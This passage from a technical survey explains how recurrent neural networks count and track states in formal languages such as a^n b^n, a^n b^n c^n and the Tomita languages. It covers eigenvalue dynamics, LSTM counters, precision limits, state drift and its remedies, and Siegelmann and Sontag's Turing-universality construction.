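They also found one especially sensitive weight from the unit that oscillates on a's to the unit that oscillates on b's. Raising it slightly made the later swings smaller for odd n and larger for even n, and lowering it did the opposite. The linear account predicts this pattern when the starting point is misplaced, because the error changes sign with every b while the correct final displacement does not. When Bodén and colleagues adjusted this weight together with two related ones in a test network, learning became much more stable.

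But bifurcations can't be the whole explanation. Tonkes and colleagues copied all the weights into and between the hidden units from a successful network and froze them, so the maps for a and b could not change and training could move only the output line. The fastest network needed 70 strings to find a correct line, but only 44% of the networks ever found one, and none passed more than 44 of its 10,000 tests. Tonkes and colleagues think the many short strings moved the line toward the saddle, where it misclassified the longer strings. Training minimizes the average squared error, which a network can reduce on common short strings while getting the rare long ones wrong.

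They therefore tried a search method that measures success directly. It makes small random changes to all the weights and keeps them only if the network predicts longer strings than before, or predicts the same strings with a lower error on the next one. This means it cannot lose a solution. In 18 of 50 runs it reached n = 12 or more, and the best network counted up to n = 53. Although the method only tests for the next value of n, the networks often improved by several values in a single step, and one went from n = 33 to n = 45.

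Eleven of the 18 successful networks counted with steadily rising or falling activations instead of oscillating. The example that Tonkes and colleagues describe uses two attracting points and no saddle. The reciprocal rule for a stable point and a saddle doesn't apply to such a network, which has to match its steps on a's and b's along the path between the two points. Gradient descent rarely finds these solutions in a form that generalizes, so oscillation was common in the earlier experiments because of the training method as well as the task.

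## Harder counting languages, spirals and finite precision

The network for a^n b^n holds only one count at a time. Some languages require a second count while the first is still in use, such as a^n b^m B^m A^n, which contains strings like aabbbBBBAA. The network can predict every symbol from the first B onward, but only if it keeps n while it counts up on the b's and down on the B's. Rodriguez and Wiles trained SRNs with five hidden units on this task, using strings with at most 12 symbols in the first half.

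### Keeping one count while making another

Before training, they wrote down a linear system that solves the problem with a separate storage unit, which copies the count of a's when the first b arrives and holds it until the A's begin. Their best trained network had no such unit. Instead, the number of a's slightly shifted the state from which the b's started, and the shift lasted until the A's began.

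The linear account of a^n b^n suggests how a network can retain n while it counts m. Let u be the state's displacement from the fixed point for b when the b's begin. The b's multiply this displacement by α^m and the B's multiply it by β^m, so after the last B the displacement is proportional to u · (αβ)^m. If αβ = 1, this value depends on u, and therefore on n, but not on m. Rodriguez and Wiles found nearly reciprocal eigenvalues for b and B, and also for a and A. When they plotted the states after the last B, with n from 2 to 6 and m up to 10, the states formed one cluster for each n.

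When a string has no b's, the network starts reading the A's from a different part of the state space. The map for A has a saddle that pulls the states for strings with and without b's together. After a^5AA and a^5b^mB^mAA, the states differed by less than 0.08 in total across all five units, so the network could process the remaining A's in the same way.

About half the networks learned to predict the transitions between symbols, and none learned the whole training set. The best one made an error on 28 of the 68 possible strings. For example, it missed the switch from B to A after two or four a's, because the clusters for those values fell on the wrong side of the output line. It did correctly process a^9 b^9 B^9 A^9, although no training string had combined nine a's with more than three b's.

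*Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) extended this work to a range of tasks. In one case the network stored a count much like an explicit storage unit. In others, it kept the information in small displacements of its trajectory, as above. Rodríguez describes the result as a set of interdependent counters. Schmidhuber, Gers and Eck objected in *Learning Nonregular Languages* (2002) that these SRNs generalized poorly to much longer strings and often failed to learn even the training set.

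### Counting by rotation

Second-order networks can also count without oscillating back and forth. Bodén and Blair trained about 1,200 of them on a^n b^n with n up to 10, and around 150 succeeded. About 80% of these used damped oscillation, and about 15% used what they call an entangled spiral. The remaining 5% moved steadily in one direction and generalized poorly.

In a spiral, each a turns the state around a fixed point and usually brings it closer. Each b turns it in the opposite direction and moves it outward, until it crosses the output line. The eigenvalues are a complex pair, r(cos θ ± i sin θ), where θ is the angle of each turn and r is the factor by which the distance changes. The averages below correspond to turns of about 60°.

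| | Damped oscillation | Entangled spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Main eigenvalue for a | −0.68 | 0.48 ± 0.83i (r = 0.97) |
| Main eigenvalue for b | −1.42 | 0.61 ± 1.08i (r = 1.27) |
| Average reach on a^n b^n | n = 18.9 | n = 12.6 |
| Best reach on a^n b^n | n = 29 | n = 19 |
| Average score on 100 strings of balanced parentheses | 78 | 52 |

Damped oscillation needs the nearly reciprocal negative eigenvalues described earlier, with the stable point for a in line with the saddle for b. A spiral needs the two fixed points to be close together, and they were 0.05 apart on average. It also needs equal angles, so that the b's undo the turns made by the a's, and the angles differed by an average of 0.03 radians (less than 2°).

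The two values of r are not reciprocals, since their product is about 1.23. In a linear system, ten a's and ten b's would leave the state about eight times too far out. The sigmoid probably corrects much of this mismatch. It flattens away from the center, so large turns shrink faster on a's and grow more slowly on b's than the eigenvalues indicate. The flattening also limits how high the network can count, because the outward spiral eventually merges with a closed curve around the fixed point, after which further b's no longer move the state outward.

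Bodén and Blair never found a spiral in an SRN of the same size. With two hidden units, the direction of rotation depends on the signs of the two connections between them. An SRN uses the same connections for both symbols, and the sigmoid's slope only rescales them by positive factors, so any rotation must be in the same direction for a and b. A second-order network can reverse the direction between symbols.

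### Balanced parentheses

The second test language allows a's to return after b's, as in aababb, so a acts as an opening parenthesis and b as a closing one. The spiral seems well suited to this language, since aa and aaaabb both leave two parentheses open and bring a spiraling network to roughly the same state. An oscillating network uses separate regions for a's and b's and has to transfer the count between them whenever the symbol changes. The change from b back to a adds the condition that the fixed point for b must lie on the line through the fixed point for a along that point's more strongly attracting direction.

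Even so, the oscillating networks did better. Bodén and Blair started with 20 networks of each type that could already process a^n b^n. After further training, six oscillating and five spiraling networks correctly predicted the end of all 20 test strings. The scores in the table come from a harder test with 100 strings and ten networks of each type. Chance may account for part of the gap, given standard deviations of 24 and 29, but the results show no sign of the expected advantage for spirals. None of the 300 networks that started from random weights learned the language.

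### Counting up and down at once

The language a^n b^n c^n is context-sensitive. A machine with a single stack can't recognize it, because checking the b's against the a's uses up the count that the c's need. Boden and Wiles (2000), in *Context-free and context-sensitive dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, found that second-order networks solve this by oscillating in two directions at once, so that they count down the a's and build a second count for the c's while reading the b's.

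Wiles and colleagues give the eigenvalues for a network with two state units. In one direction, each a shrinks a displacement by a factor of −0.725, and each b expands it by a factor of −1.42. In a second direction, each b shrinks a displacement by a factor of −0.762, and each c expands it by a factor of −1.34. The products of the two pairs are 1.03 and 1.02, so each expansion nearly cancels the matching contraction. Going from a^n b^n to a^n b^n c^n crosses a boundary between language classes in the Chomsky hierarchy, but the network only requires a second matched pair of eigenvalues.

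Although this solution is simple, Boden and Wiles report that learning was unreliable. They also report that the learned solutions generalized well beyond the training data. Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, summarize the same work less favorably. They write that after training up to n = 10, the best networks reached n = 12, in 8% of trials. According to Wiles and colleagues, SRNs seem unable to learn this language by back-propagation, although one with three hidden units learned it by hill climbing.

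### How precision limits the count

All these networks represent larger counts as smaller distances, so numerical precision limits how far they can count. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, neighboring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10^(−8) apart. At a rate of −0.7, a deviation of 1 shrinks to this spacing after about 47 steps. With 64 bits, the limit is about 103 steps, so doubling the storage only roughly doubles the count. A rate of −0.95 would allow about 324 steps at 32 bits, but would bring the weights closer to the bifurcation at −1.

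In a^n b^m B^m A^n, the displacement that encodes n also shrinks with every b, so both counts draw on the same precision. At a rate of −0.7, the limit of 47 therefore applies roughly to n + m. A full stack needs even more precision. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) consider a stack stored as a number g, where pushing a 0 changes g to g/4 + 1/4. They estimate that 32-bit arithmetic allows about 15 pushes.

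The networks trained by gradient descent failed well before these limits, so mismatched rates were usually the more immediate problem. But better training could raise the point of failure only as far as the limit set by precision. Wiles and colleagues argue that precision is a better measure of such a network's resources than memory. They point out that a computer with four gigabytes of memory is also strictly a finite automaton, though nobody finds that description useful. The comparison makes the network look more capable than it is, because an extra bit doubles how far a computer can count with an integer but adds only about two steps when used for the network state above.

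### Counting by addition

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, can use its precision more like a computer does. It is a gated recurrent network, which means that some of its units control how much of the state it keeps and how much it changes. Each memory cell c follows

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

The forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change g_t lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1, and g_t is 1 on the symbol a and −1 on the symbol b, the cell state updates by c → c + 1 on each a and c → c − 1 on each b. These maps have slope 1 and no fixed point, and successive counts stay one unit apart. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, such a counter is exact up to 2^24, or about 16.8 million.

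Gers and Schmidhuber's *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* presented LSTM variants as the first recurrent networks to learn a context-sensitive language. Bodén and Wiles (2002) replied in *On learning context-free and context-sensitive languages* that second-order networks had learned one too, by a qualitatively different mechanism. They were right, but LSTMs generalized to much longer strings. Gers and colleagues trained LSTMs with two memory cells on a^n b^n c^n with n up to 10. On average the networks generalized to n = 28, and the best one reached n = 52. Training with n up to 40 was enough to generalize to every n up to 500, the largest value tested.

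One cell compared the a's with the b's, and the other compared the b's with the c's. When Gers and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a Kalman filter, which also uses information from earlier steps to update the weights, the largest n that networks could handle after training up to n = 10 rose to an average of 434 with one setting. With another setting, one network handled n = 10,000.

### What Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proved

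Weiss and colleagues compared what different recurrent networks can do at finite precision when they read one symbol per step. The units of an SRN are bounded, so at finite precision each has only finitely many values. The same is true of the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM:

h_t = z_t · h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) · p_t

The proposal p_t lies between −1 and 1, and the new state is a weighted average of the proposal and the old state, so the state stays in that range. An LSTM's cell state can grow without bound because its two gates are separate and can both be 1. A network of ReLU units can also count without bound, since its activations have no upper limit.

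A bounded network might count in binary, with the signs of several units as digits. Weiss and colleagues proved that an SRN can't do this if one symbol has to raise the count and another has to lower it. Take the middle digit of a three-digit counter. From 001, counting up gives 010 and counting down gives 000, so the "up" symbol must give the middle unit a larger input than the "down" symbol does. From 011, counting up gives 100 and counting down gives 010, so the "up" symbol must give it a smaller input. But in an SRN a symbol only adds a constant to each unit's input, so the difference between the two symbols' effects on that input is the same in every state. The argument does not cover second-order networks.

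"Finite precision" here limits how finely the network can divide a range but not how large its numbers can become. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) uses a stricter definition, under which the state has only finitely many possible values. Simple recurrent networks then recognize exactly the regular languages, even with ReLU units. An LSTM with a fixed number of bits is also a finite automaton under this definition. In practice, the difference is between a counting limit in the millions and one in the tens or hundreds.

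Counters also have limits. Weiss and colleagues model the LSTM as a finite automaton with k counters, each of which can go up or down by 1, stay the same or return to 0. Such a machine can recognize a^n b^n c^n with two counters. It cannot recognize general palindromes, which consist of any string of a's and b's, a marker x and then the string's reverse. With q automaton states, the machine has at most q(2m + 1)^k configurations after m symbols, which is fewer than the 2^m possible strings once m is large enough. With one counter and four automaton states, for example, there are at most 52 configurations for 64 strings at m = 6. Two different strings must then share a configuration, so the machine processes whatever follows them identically and cannot accept only the correct reversal for each. The restricted palindromes of Rodriguez and Wiles avoid this problem because two counts describe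 them completely.

### Do trained networks count exactly?

Weiss and colleagues trained networks with ten units on a^n b^n up to n = 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256, and its activations showed a clear counter. The GRU wrongly accepted strings with one extra b from n = 39 onward, well within its training range. When trained on a^n b^n c^n up to n = 50, the LSTM began to accept wrong strings above n = 100.

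They attribute the LSTM's failures to gates that do not quite reach 1. Suppose the cell rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b. After n of each, it is at 0.01n instead of 0, and with a threshold midway between the last two values it fails at n = 49. By the earlier estimate, a 1% mismatch would make an oscillating network fail after about n = 33, so counting by addition is not much more tolerant of unequal steps. Its advantage is that the steps can become nearly equal without fine tuning. A gate with a weighted input of 10 has the value 0.99995, and lowering the input to 9 changes that value by less than 0.0001.

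In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) tested whether training achieves this. They trained networks with a single recurrent cell on balanced parentheses of up to 50 symbols, then gave them 100 strings of 1,000 symbols each. The table shows averages over ten networks of each type; the ten ReLU networks were the best of 30.

| Network | Correct strings, 52–100 symbols | First error in strings of 1,000 symbols |
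|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | symbol 917 |
| ReLU | 74.2% | symbol 872 |
| GRU | 92.5% | symbol 473 |

None of the LSTMs or GRUs processed any long string completely correctly, while one ReLU network did so for 4% of them. The task was easier than full recognition because no test string contained an unmatched closing parenthesis.

On strings of 500 opening parentheses followed by 500 closing ones, the GRUs went wrong soon after the closing parentheses began. The ReLU networks failed mostly at the very end, where the count should have returned to 0. Most LSTMs reached 0 slightly too early, as they would if the forget gate leaked. If f = 0.9999 and each step is exactly 1, the cell climbs to about 488 instead of 500 and returns to 0 after 476 closing parentheses. At f = 0.999, it returns after only 332. El-Naggar and colleagues found saturated gates in only a few networks, and longer training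 did not produce an LSTM that solved the long strings. The ReLU network needs only two steps of equal size, with no saturation, which may be why one occasionally came closer to solving them.

Weights that count exactly exist. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) follows Weiss and colleagues' recipe to build an LSTM for a^n b^n by hand. It also describes earlier work by Lan and colleagues, who trained networks to minimize description length, which is the length of the network's description plus that of the data given the network. The resulting networks were provably correct on a^n b^n for strings of any length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) also starts from the fact that some networks solve a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and balanced parentheses perfectly. These results suggest that the main obstacle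 is the training objective. On short strings, a slightly leaky counter has almost the same error as an exact one, while a description-length penalty can favor simple, exact weights.

Trained networks have done better on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), a GRU learned to control binary addition, which requires remembering a carry rather than an unbounded count. After 500,000 training updates, it was exact at length 5,000 on random inputs, but only up to length 526 when each number repeated a single digit. By 900,000 updates, it was also exact at length 5,000 on the repeated-digit inputs.

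## Why learned states drift on long strings

Networks trained on regular languages often fail on long strings, even though these languages need only a fixed amount of memory and so don't require a network to pack an ever larger count into ever smaller distances. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, found that second-order networks form clusters of states that act like an automaton's states, but that these clusters break down as strings get longer. Later authors call this instability or state drift.

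### Clusters that merge

Their conference paper, *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, describes networks with four or five hidden units. The tasks were Tomita's languages 1, 4, 5 and 7, and a vending machine that accepts a sequence of coins once they total more than 30 cents. Each training set had 100 to 300 random strings, with a maximum length between 10 and 20, and the networks learned them in fewer than 500 epochs.

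One network learned language 4 (strings without 000) from 100 strings of at most 15 symbols. On these strings, its states formed well-separated clusters, and each bit moved the state from one cluster to another. Zeng and colleagues then tested it on strings of up to 50 symbols. After about the 15th symbol, the states left their clusters along S-shaped curves and collected in the middle of the state space, where the network could not give a definite answer. The same happened in 14 of 15 trained networks, excluding the vending machine, which accepts every long string. The conference paper reports a substantial drop in accuracy on long strings but gives no percentages.

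Merging helped in van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks because it joined only states that required the same future answers, whereas in Zeng and colleagues' networks, states that required different answers merged.

### What keeps two states apart

Consider a symbol that should leave the automaton's state unchanged, like 0 in the parity task. A single unit reads this symbol repeatedly and applies the map x → σ(w(x − 0.5)). Two activations at equal distances below and above 0.5 stand for the two automaton states. If the gap between them is D, the gap after one more symbol is

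D′ = tanh( wD / 4 )

The table follows the gap for two weights.

| Symbols read | w = 3.8, gap starts at 0.8 | w = 5, gap starts at 0.8 | w = 5, gap starts at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.641 | 0.762 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 0.381 | 0.717 | 0.478 |
| 10 | 0.253 | 0.711 | 0.673 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0.710 | 0.710 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.710 | 0.710 |

With w = 3.8, the slope at 0.5 is 0.95 and the gap keeps shrinking. After ten symbols an output layer can still easily tell the two states apart, but after 50 a slightly misplaced threshold is enough to confuse them, as in Pollack's parity network before its bifurcation. With w = 5, the slope at 0.5 is 1.25 and the gap settles at 0.71 from either starting value, so the map restores the gap when something has reduced it.

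Forcada's definition, given earlier, requires every symbol to carry each state region into the region that the automaton's table specifies. Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, designed networks that meet this condition, with a forbidden band between low and high activations. In the example with w = 5, let the low region run from 0 to 0.2. The map sends its upper edge to σ(−1.5) = 0.18, so a state in this region never leaves. With w = 3.8, the edge moves to 0.24, outside the region, and the next step starts from there. The same happens with any region whose upper edge is below 0.5. (Casey proved a related theorem for networks with noise.)

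A network can satisfy the condition for some states and not others, as Tino and colleagues' two-unit network did for its four-state automaton.

Errors can also build up while the gap stays constant. Suppose a linear unit copies its own value, 0 or 1, at each step, and each step adds an error of 0.01 to the lower value. That value reaches a threshold of 0.5 after 50 steps. In the sigmoid unit with w = 5, the same error pushes the low state only about 0.03 away from its resting value, because each step also removes about a third of the existing displacement.

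### Step functions in the feedback

A step function would prevent drift by limiting each hidden unit to two values, but its slope is zero except at the jump, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Zeng and colleagues first tried adding the step function after ordinary training. In the language 4 example, accuracy on the training set fell from 100% to 85%, and was even lower on longer strings. The network had formed its clusters without the threshold, so the thresholded values didn't match them.

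They therefore used the step function during training as well:

h_i(t) = σ( Σ_j W_ij s_j(t−1) )

s_i(t) = 0.8 if h_i(t) ≥ 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise

W is the weight matrix for the current symbol, and only the two-valued s feeds back. The learning rule updates the weights using the slope of the sigmoid, h_i(1 − h_i), in place of the slope of the step, which the true derivative would need. Zeng and colleagues call the result a pseudo-gradient. It indicates which way to push a unit and how close the unit is to switching, but it is not the gradient of the actual error.

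On the same language 4 data, the trained network used six isolated states, which formed an automaton that reduced to the correct four-state one. States cannot drift in such a network, because four units allow at most 16 states however long the string is. The network is therefore a finite automaton, but it can still be the wrong one if the training strings don't rule out the alternatives.

The discretized networks took about 30% more epochs on average, although the one for language 4 needed only 27, compared with 52 for the ordinary network. Before training could stop, discretized networks had to classify every training string without error, while ordinary ones only had to come within 0.2 of each target.

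### Learned centers in DOLCE

Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, object that the step function makes the error surface mostly flat, with sudden jumps. Their architecture, DOLCE, learns the values it snaps the state to.

DOLCE treats each observed state h as one of T "true" states, c_1 to c_T, displaced by noise from inaccurate weights. The noise around c_i is Gaussian with standard deviation v_i, and q_i is the prior probability of c_i. By Bayes' rule, the probability that h came from c_i is

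p_i = q_i g_i(h) / Σ_j q_j g_j(h)

where g_i is the Gaussian density around c_i. Before reading the next symbol, the network replaces h with the weighted average

Σ_i p_i c_i

The average changes smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust the centers, spreads and priors together with the weights. Picking the most probable center instead would bring back the problem of the step function.

For example, a unit has centers at 0.2 and 0.8, equal priors and an observed state h of 0.6. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the posterior-weighted average of the centers is about 0.60, so the state hardly moves. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is 0.798, almost exactly the upper center. For two centers, the average is a sigmoid function of h, and its slope halfway between them exceeds 1 when the standard deviation is less than half the distance between them. The maps with w = 5 and w = 3.8 also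 differed in whether their slope exceeded 1. DOLCE ties the variances to the training error, so they shrink as the network improves, and the state is pulled more sharply toward the centers until it is effectively assigned to a single one.

Training starts with many centers. The cost function includes a penalty proportional to the entropy of the priors, which is largest when all are equal, so unneeded centers lose their probability and drop out. If T is too small for the task, the training error can't reach zero and the user has to start again with a larger T.

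Das and Mozer trained ten networks for each of the seven Tomita languages, using 50 to 150 strings per language. The longest training strings had between 5 and 10 symbols. On 3,000 new strings per language, DOLCE made fewer errors than an ordinary network, a network discretized after training, and a version of Zeng and colleagues' method. However, Das and Mozer replaced every run that failed to fit its training set, so the comparison doesn't show how often each method trains successfully. They also chose the learning rate and the penalty separately for each language.

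Like the step function, DOLCE assumes that the task needs only finitely many states, which rules out unlimited counting. It may still help where no small automaton fits the data. In preliminary tests on noisy records of software development, its predictions were at least three times as accurate as those of an ordinary recurrent network.

### How large the weights must be

Omlin and Giles (1994), in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a network of ordinary sigmoid units can also stay correct on strings of any length. They built the network from a known automaton, without training. It is second-order and uses n + 1 units for an automaton with n states. Each state has a unit that is near 1 when the automaton is in that state and near 0 otherwise, and the extra unit indicates whether the string is accepted.

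If the symbol a takes state j to a different state i, the weight for that symbol from unit j to unit i is +H, and the weight from unit j to itself is −H. If the symbol leaves state j unchanged, the weight from unit j to itself is +H. The weight from unit j to the answer unit is +H if the next state is accepting and −H if it is not. Every state unit has a bias of −H/2, and all other weights are zero.

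If the units for inactive states were exactly 0, the unit for the next state would compute σ(H(x − 0.5)), which is the map above with w = H. The unit would therefore have two stable values only if H were above 4, and at H = 6 they would be about 0.07 and 0.93.

The inactive units are not exactly 0, and their small signals add up when several states lead to the same next state. Carrasco and colleagues analyzed a similar network without the −H weights. If at most r states lead to the same state on one symbol, the low signals stay below a bound ε as long as

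σ( H(rε − 1/2) ) ≤ ε

For r = 1, any H above 4 allows an ε that satisfies this condition and leaves room for a separate high signal. The smallest workable weight H grows slowly with r, from about 7.2 at r = 2 to 11.5 at r = 10 and 16.9 at r = 100.

Omlin and Giles tested their construction on random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states. All three networks classified 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols perfectly once the weight H was slightly above 6. For the 100-state automaton, the proof guarantees correct behavior only from H = 13.8, because it assumes the worst case, while a state in a random automaton has on average only one incoming transition per symbol. When Omlin and Giles redirected more and more transitions to a single state, the necessary weight generally rose, until about 75% of the states led there and the automaton became degenerate. To keep answers correct, the weights must also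 grow without limit as the number of states increases, because the answer unit adds up small signals from all the state units.

The construction requires someone to know the automaton already, and Omlin and Giles do not claim that training can find such weights. Large weights also make further training difficult. At H = 6, the slope at the stable values is about 0.39, so only about 0.01% of the training error signal remains after it passes back through ten steps. At H = 13.8, only 1.4% remains after one step. Carrasco and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest weights that would work, because a user might want to build in partial knowledge of an automaton and then train the network on examples.

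### Noise during training

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, obtained stable states in trained networks by adding noise. They used an SRN with 20 tanh units, whose activations lie between −1 and 1:

h(t) = tanh( W h(t−1) + V u(t) + h(t−1) ∘ X + b )

X is a vector of random numbers, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in most runs, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

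A unit can give a reliable output under this noise only where the tanh curve is flat. Suppose its previous activation was 0.76 and its summed input without noise is 1. A disturbance of one standard deviation then moves the output to 0.23 or 0.94, depending on its sign. If the previous activation was close to 1 and the input is 5, the same disturbance leaves the output above 0.999. Training therefore pushes the active units into saturation. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes unneeded units toward 0, where the noise doesn't disturb them because it is multiplied by the previous activation.

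The networks learned parity, all seven Tomita languages, a language of strings that start with b and end with a, and addition in bases 2 and 4. In a network for Tomita's language 3, only four of the 20 units were active, and their activations were always near −1 or 1. These activations formed eight clusters, which reduced to the correct five-state automaton. In a network for base-4 addition, only one unit had substantial weights back into the recurrent layer, and it probably held the carry.

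To test stability, Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained 20 networks per task on strings of at most 100 symbols and ran them on strings of a million. On language 3 and the b…a language, accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. An LSTM began to fail at around 300,000 symbols on language 3, and much earlier on the other task, where the network has to retain the first symbol until the end. Oliva and Lago-Fernández also displaced their networks' states with random noise of up to 0.2 standard deviations per unit. The states returned to the cluster centers within a few symbols, as the region condition requires.

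This method needs neither a known automaton nor a step function, but it has no guarantee for any particular network. On some tasks, it worked better when the noise started at zero and increased during training. The long-string comparison is between a noisy SRN and an LSTM, so it doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of the architecture. Because the active units end up nearly binary, the method suits finite automata much better than counting by small displacements.

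### Drift in recent recurrent models

Many newer recurrent models have a linear step, and Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved that such a step can't correct the errors that matter. Take a string that should leave every automaton state unchanged, such as 11 in parity. In a linear model, it applies a map h → Ah + b. If this map returns the reference states c_1 and c_2 exactly to themselves, subtracting one equation from the other gives

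A(c_1 − c_2) = c_1 − c_2

A therefore leaves the direction between the two states unchanged, so any error along that direction keeps its size. If training leaves a small inaccuracy that points the same way at each step, the total error grows in proportion to the length of the string, as in the linear unit that copied its value.

Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, counting modulo 6 and tracking the order of three objects as the input rearranged them. The table gives the longest tested length at which each model's best two-layer version was still at least 90% accurate.

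| Model | Recurrent step | Parity | Modulo 6 | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | linear | 60 | 60 | did not learn |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | linear | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | linear | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Token-gated network | linear | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| SRN with tanh units | nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Parity is a weak test of error correction, because an uncorrected error only changes sign with each 1, and the binary answer can stay correct despite it. The token-gated network's result on the third task shows that a linear model can sometimes work on strings far longer than those it was trained on without correcting errors. On that task, one-layer SRNs also reached 1,000 symbols when ReLU or several other nonlinear functions replaced tanh. Rescaling the whole state vector, which is also nonlinear, did not work.

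Chung and colleagues measured drift by dividing the average spread of the states within a cluster by the distance between the two closest clusters. When this ratio is above one half, a typical state may lie closer to another cluster's center than to its own. The step at which a linear model's ratio passed one half predicted the length at which the model failed, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. The models usually failed somewhat after that step, at a median ratio of 0.97.

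They also disturbed the states of trained models to see whether the resulting errors would disappear. The errors disappeared in Mamba, but only because the model shrinks its whole state at every step, which also erases the differences between clusters. The unit with w = 3.8 did the same. The tanh network removed errors along the directions that separated its states while keeping the states apart.

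Recurrent language models also fail on long inputs, although there are no known automaton states to compare their states with. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, found that several such models predict less well beyond the training length. In a small Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. They argue that the models fail because they reach states that did not occur in training. Large values alone don't explain the failure, since a repaired model had an even larger state at almost every position.

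Their most practical fix is to continue training briefly, starting each sequence from the final state of another one instead of from zero. After 500 such steps, about 0.1% of the original training budget, models trained on 2,000-token sequences worked on sequences of 128,000 tokens. In the small Mamba-2 model, the spread of the state also no longer changed much beyond the training length.

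## What noise leaves of continuous computation

State drift occurs when small errors accumulate because a network's maps don't correct them. Theorems from the 1990s established what recurrent networks can compute without such errors, and how much of this they can still compute with them.

### Turing machines in exact arithmetic

A Turing machine is a finite automaton with an unlimited tape that it can read, write and move along, and it can carry out any computer program. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine if their arithmetic is exact. Each unit adds its weighted inputs and applies a simplified sigmoid, σ(x), to the sum. This function equals x between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it.

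The tape becomes two stacks, one for the symbols to the left of the reading position and one for those to the right. To move along the tape, the machine pops a symbol from one stack and pushes it onto the other. The network stores each stack as the base-4 digits of a single activation q, starting with the top of the stack. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, and the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1.

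| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| push the symbol I (0 or 1) | q → q/4 + (2I + 1)/4 |
| read the top symbol | σ(4q − 2) |
| check that the stack is not empty | σ(4q) |
| pop the top symbol I | q → 4q − 2I − 1 |

An empty stack has q = 0. Pushing 1 gives q = 0.75, and then pushing 0 gives q = 0.4375. Reading the top gives σ(−0.25) = 0, which is correct. Popping this 0 returns q to 0.75, and reading the top then gives σ(1) = 1.

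Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 leaves gaps between the possible values of q. If the top symbol is 0, q is at least 0.25 and less than 0.5, and if it is 1, q is at least 0.75. In ordinary binary the two ranges would touch, and no continuous function could separate them in one step.

The network must also be able to leave a stack alone, which seems to require multiplying q by a control signal. Pollack had conjectured that a universal network needs such products. Siegelmann and Sontag avoided them by using negative inputs to switch units off. If the control signal c is 1 for "pop" and 0 for "do nothing", the update is

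q → σ( σ(4q − 2I + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c) )

When c = 0, the first inner term is 0 because 4q is less than 4, and the second is q. When c = 1, the second is 0 and the first is the popped value.

A network of 1,058 units is enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The simulation time grows only in proportion to the Turing machine's running time. *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks* (Kilian and Siegelmann, 1996) extended universality to networks with the standard sigmoid, again without noise. Universality also means that no algorithm can decide, for every network of the 1992 type and every starting state, whether the network ever comes to rest, which limits any analysis based on fixed points.

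The stack encoding is very sensitive to errors, because each pop multiplies an error in q by four. An error of 0.001 grows to 0.256 after four pops, more than the 0.25 gap between the two ranges. The fifth symbol from the top may then be unreadable.

### Why a robust network needs attractors

In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, Casey (1996) worked out what the state space must look like if a network performs a finite-state computation robustly. "Robustly" means that the network answers correctly on strings of every length even if noise shifts its state by up to some fixed distance ε at each step. The noise Casey had in mind was the rounding error of a digital computer.

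The theorem has two parts. First, the state space must contain a separate closed region for each state of the smallest automaton that does the same computation. Each region must have a nonempty interior, so it can't be just a point or a curve. A network started anywhere in a region gives the same answers as the automaton started in the corresponding state. Second, if a symbol leaves an automaton state unchanged, the map for that symbol must have an attractor in the corresponding region.

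As described earlier, Forcada used such regions to define when a network behaves as an automaton. Casey proved that a robust network must have them. To see why, for each automaton state q, let R_q be the set of all states the network can reach under the noise after reading a string that leads to q.

- These sets can't overlap. The smallest automaton has no redundant states, so for any two of its states some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. From a shared point, the network would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.
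- Each set has a minimum size, because the noise can move the state to any point within ε of where the map sends it.
- If the symbol a leaves q unchanged, the map f_a must carry R_q into itself with a margin of ε to spare, since otherwise the noise could push the state out. Applying f_a again and again confines the state to a sequence of nested sets, and their intersection contains an attractor.

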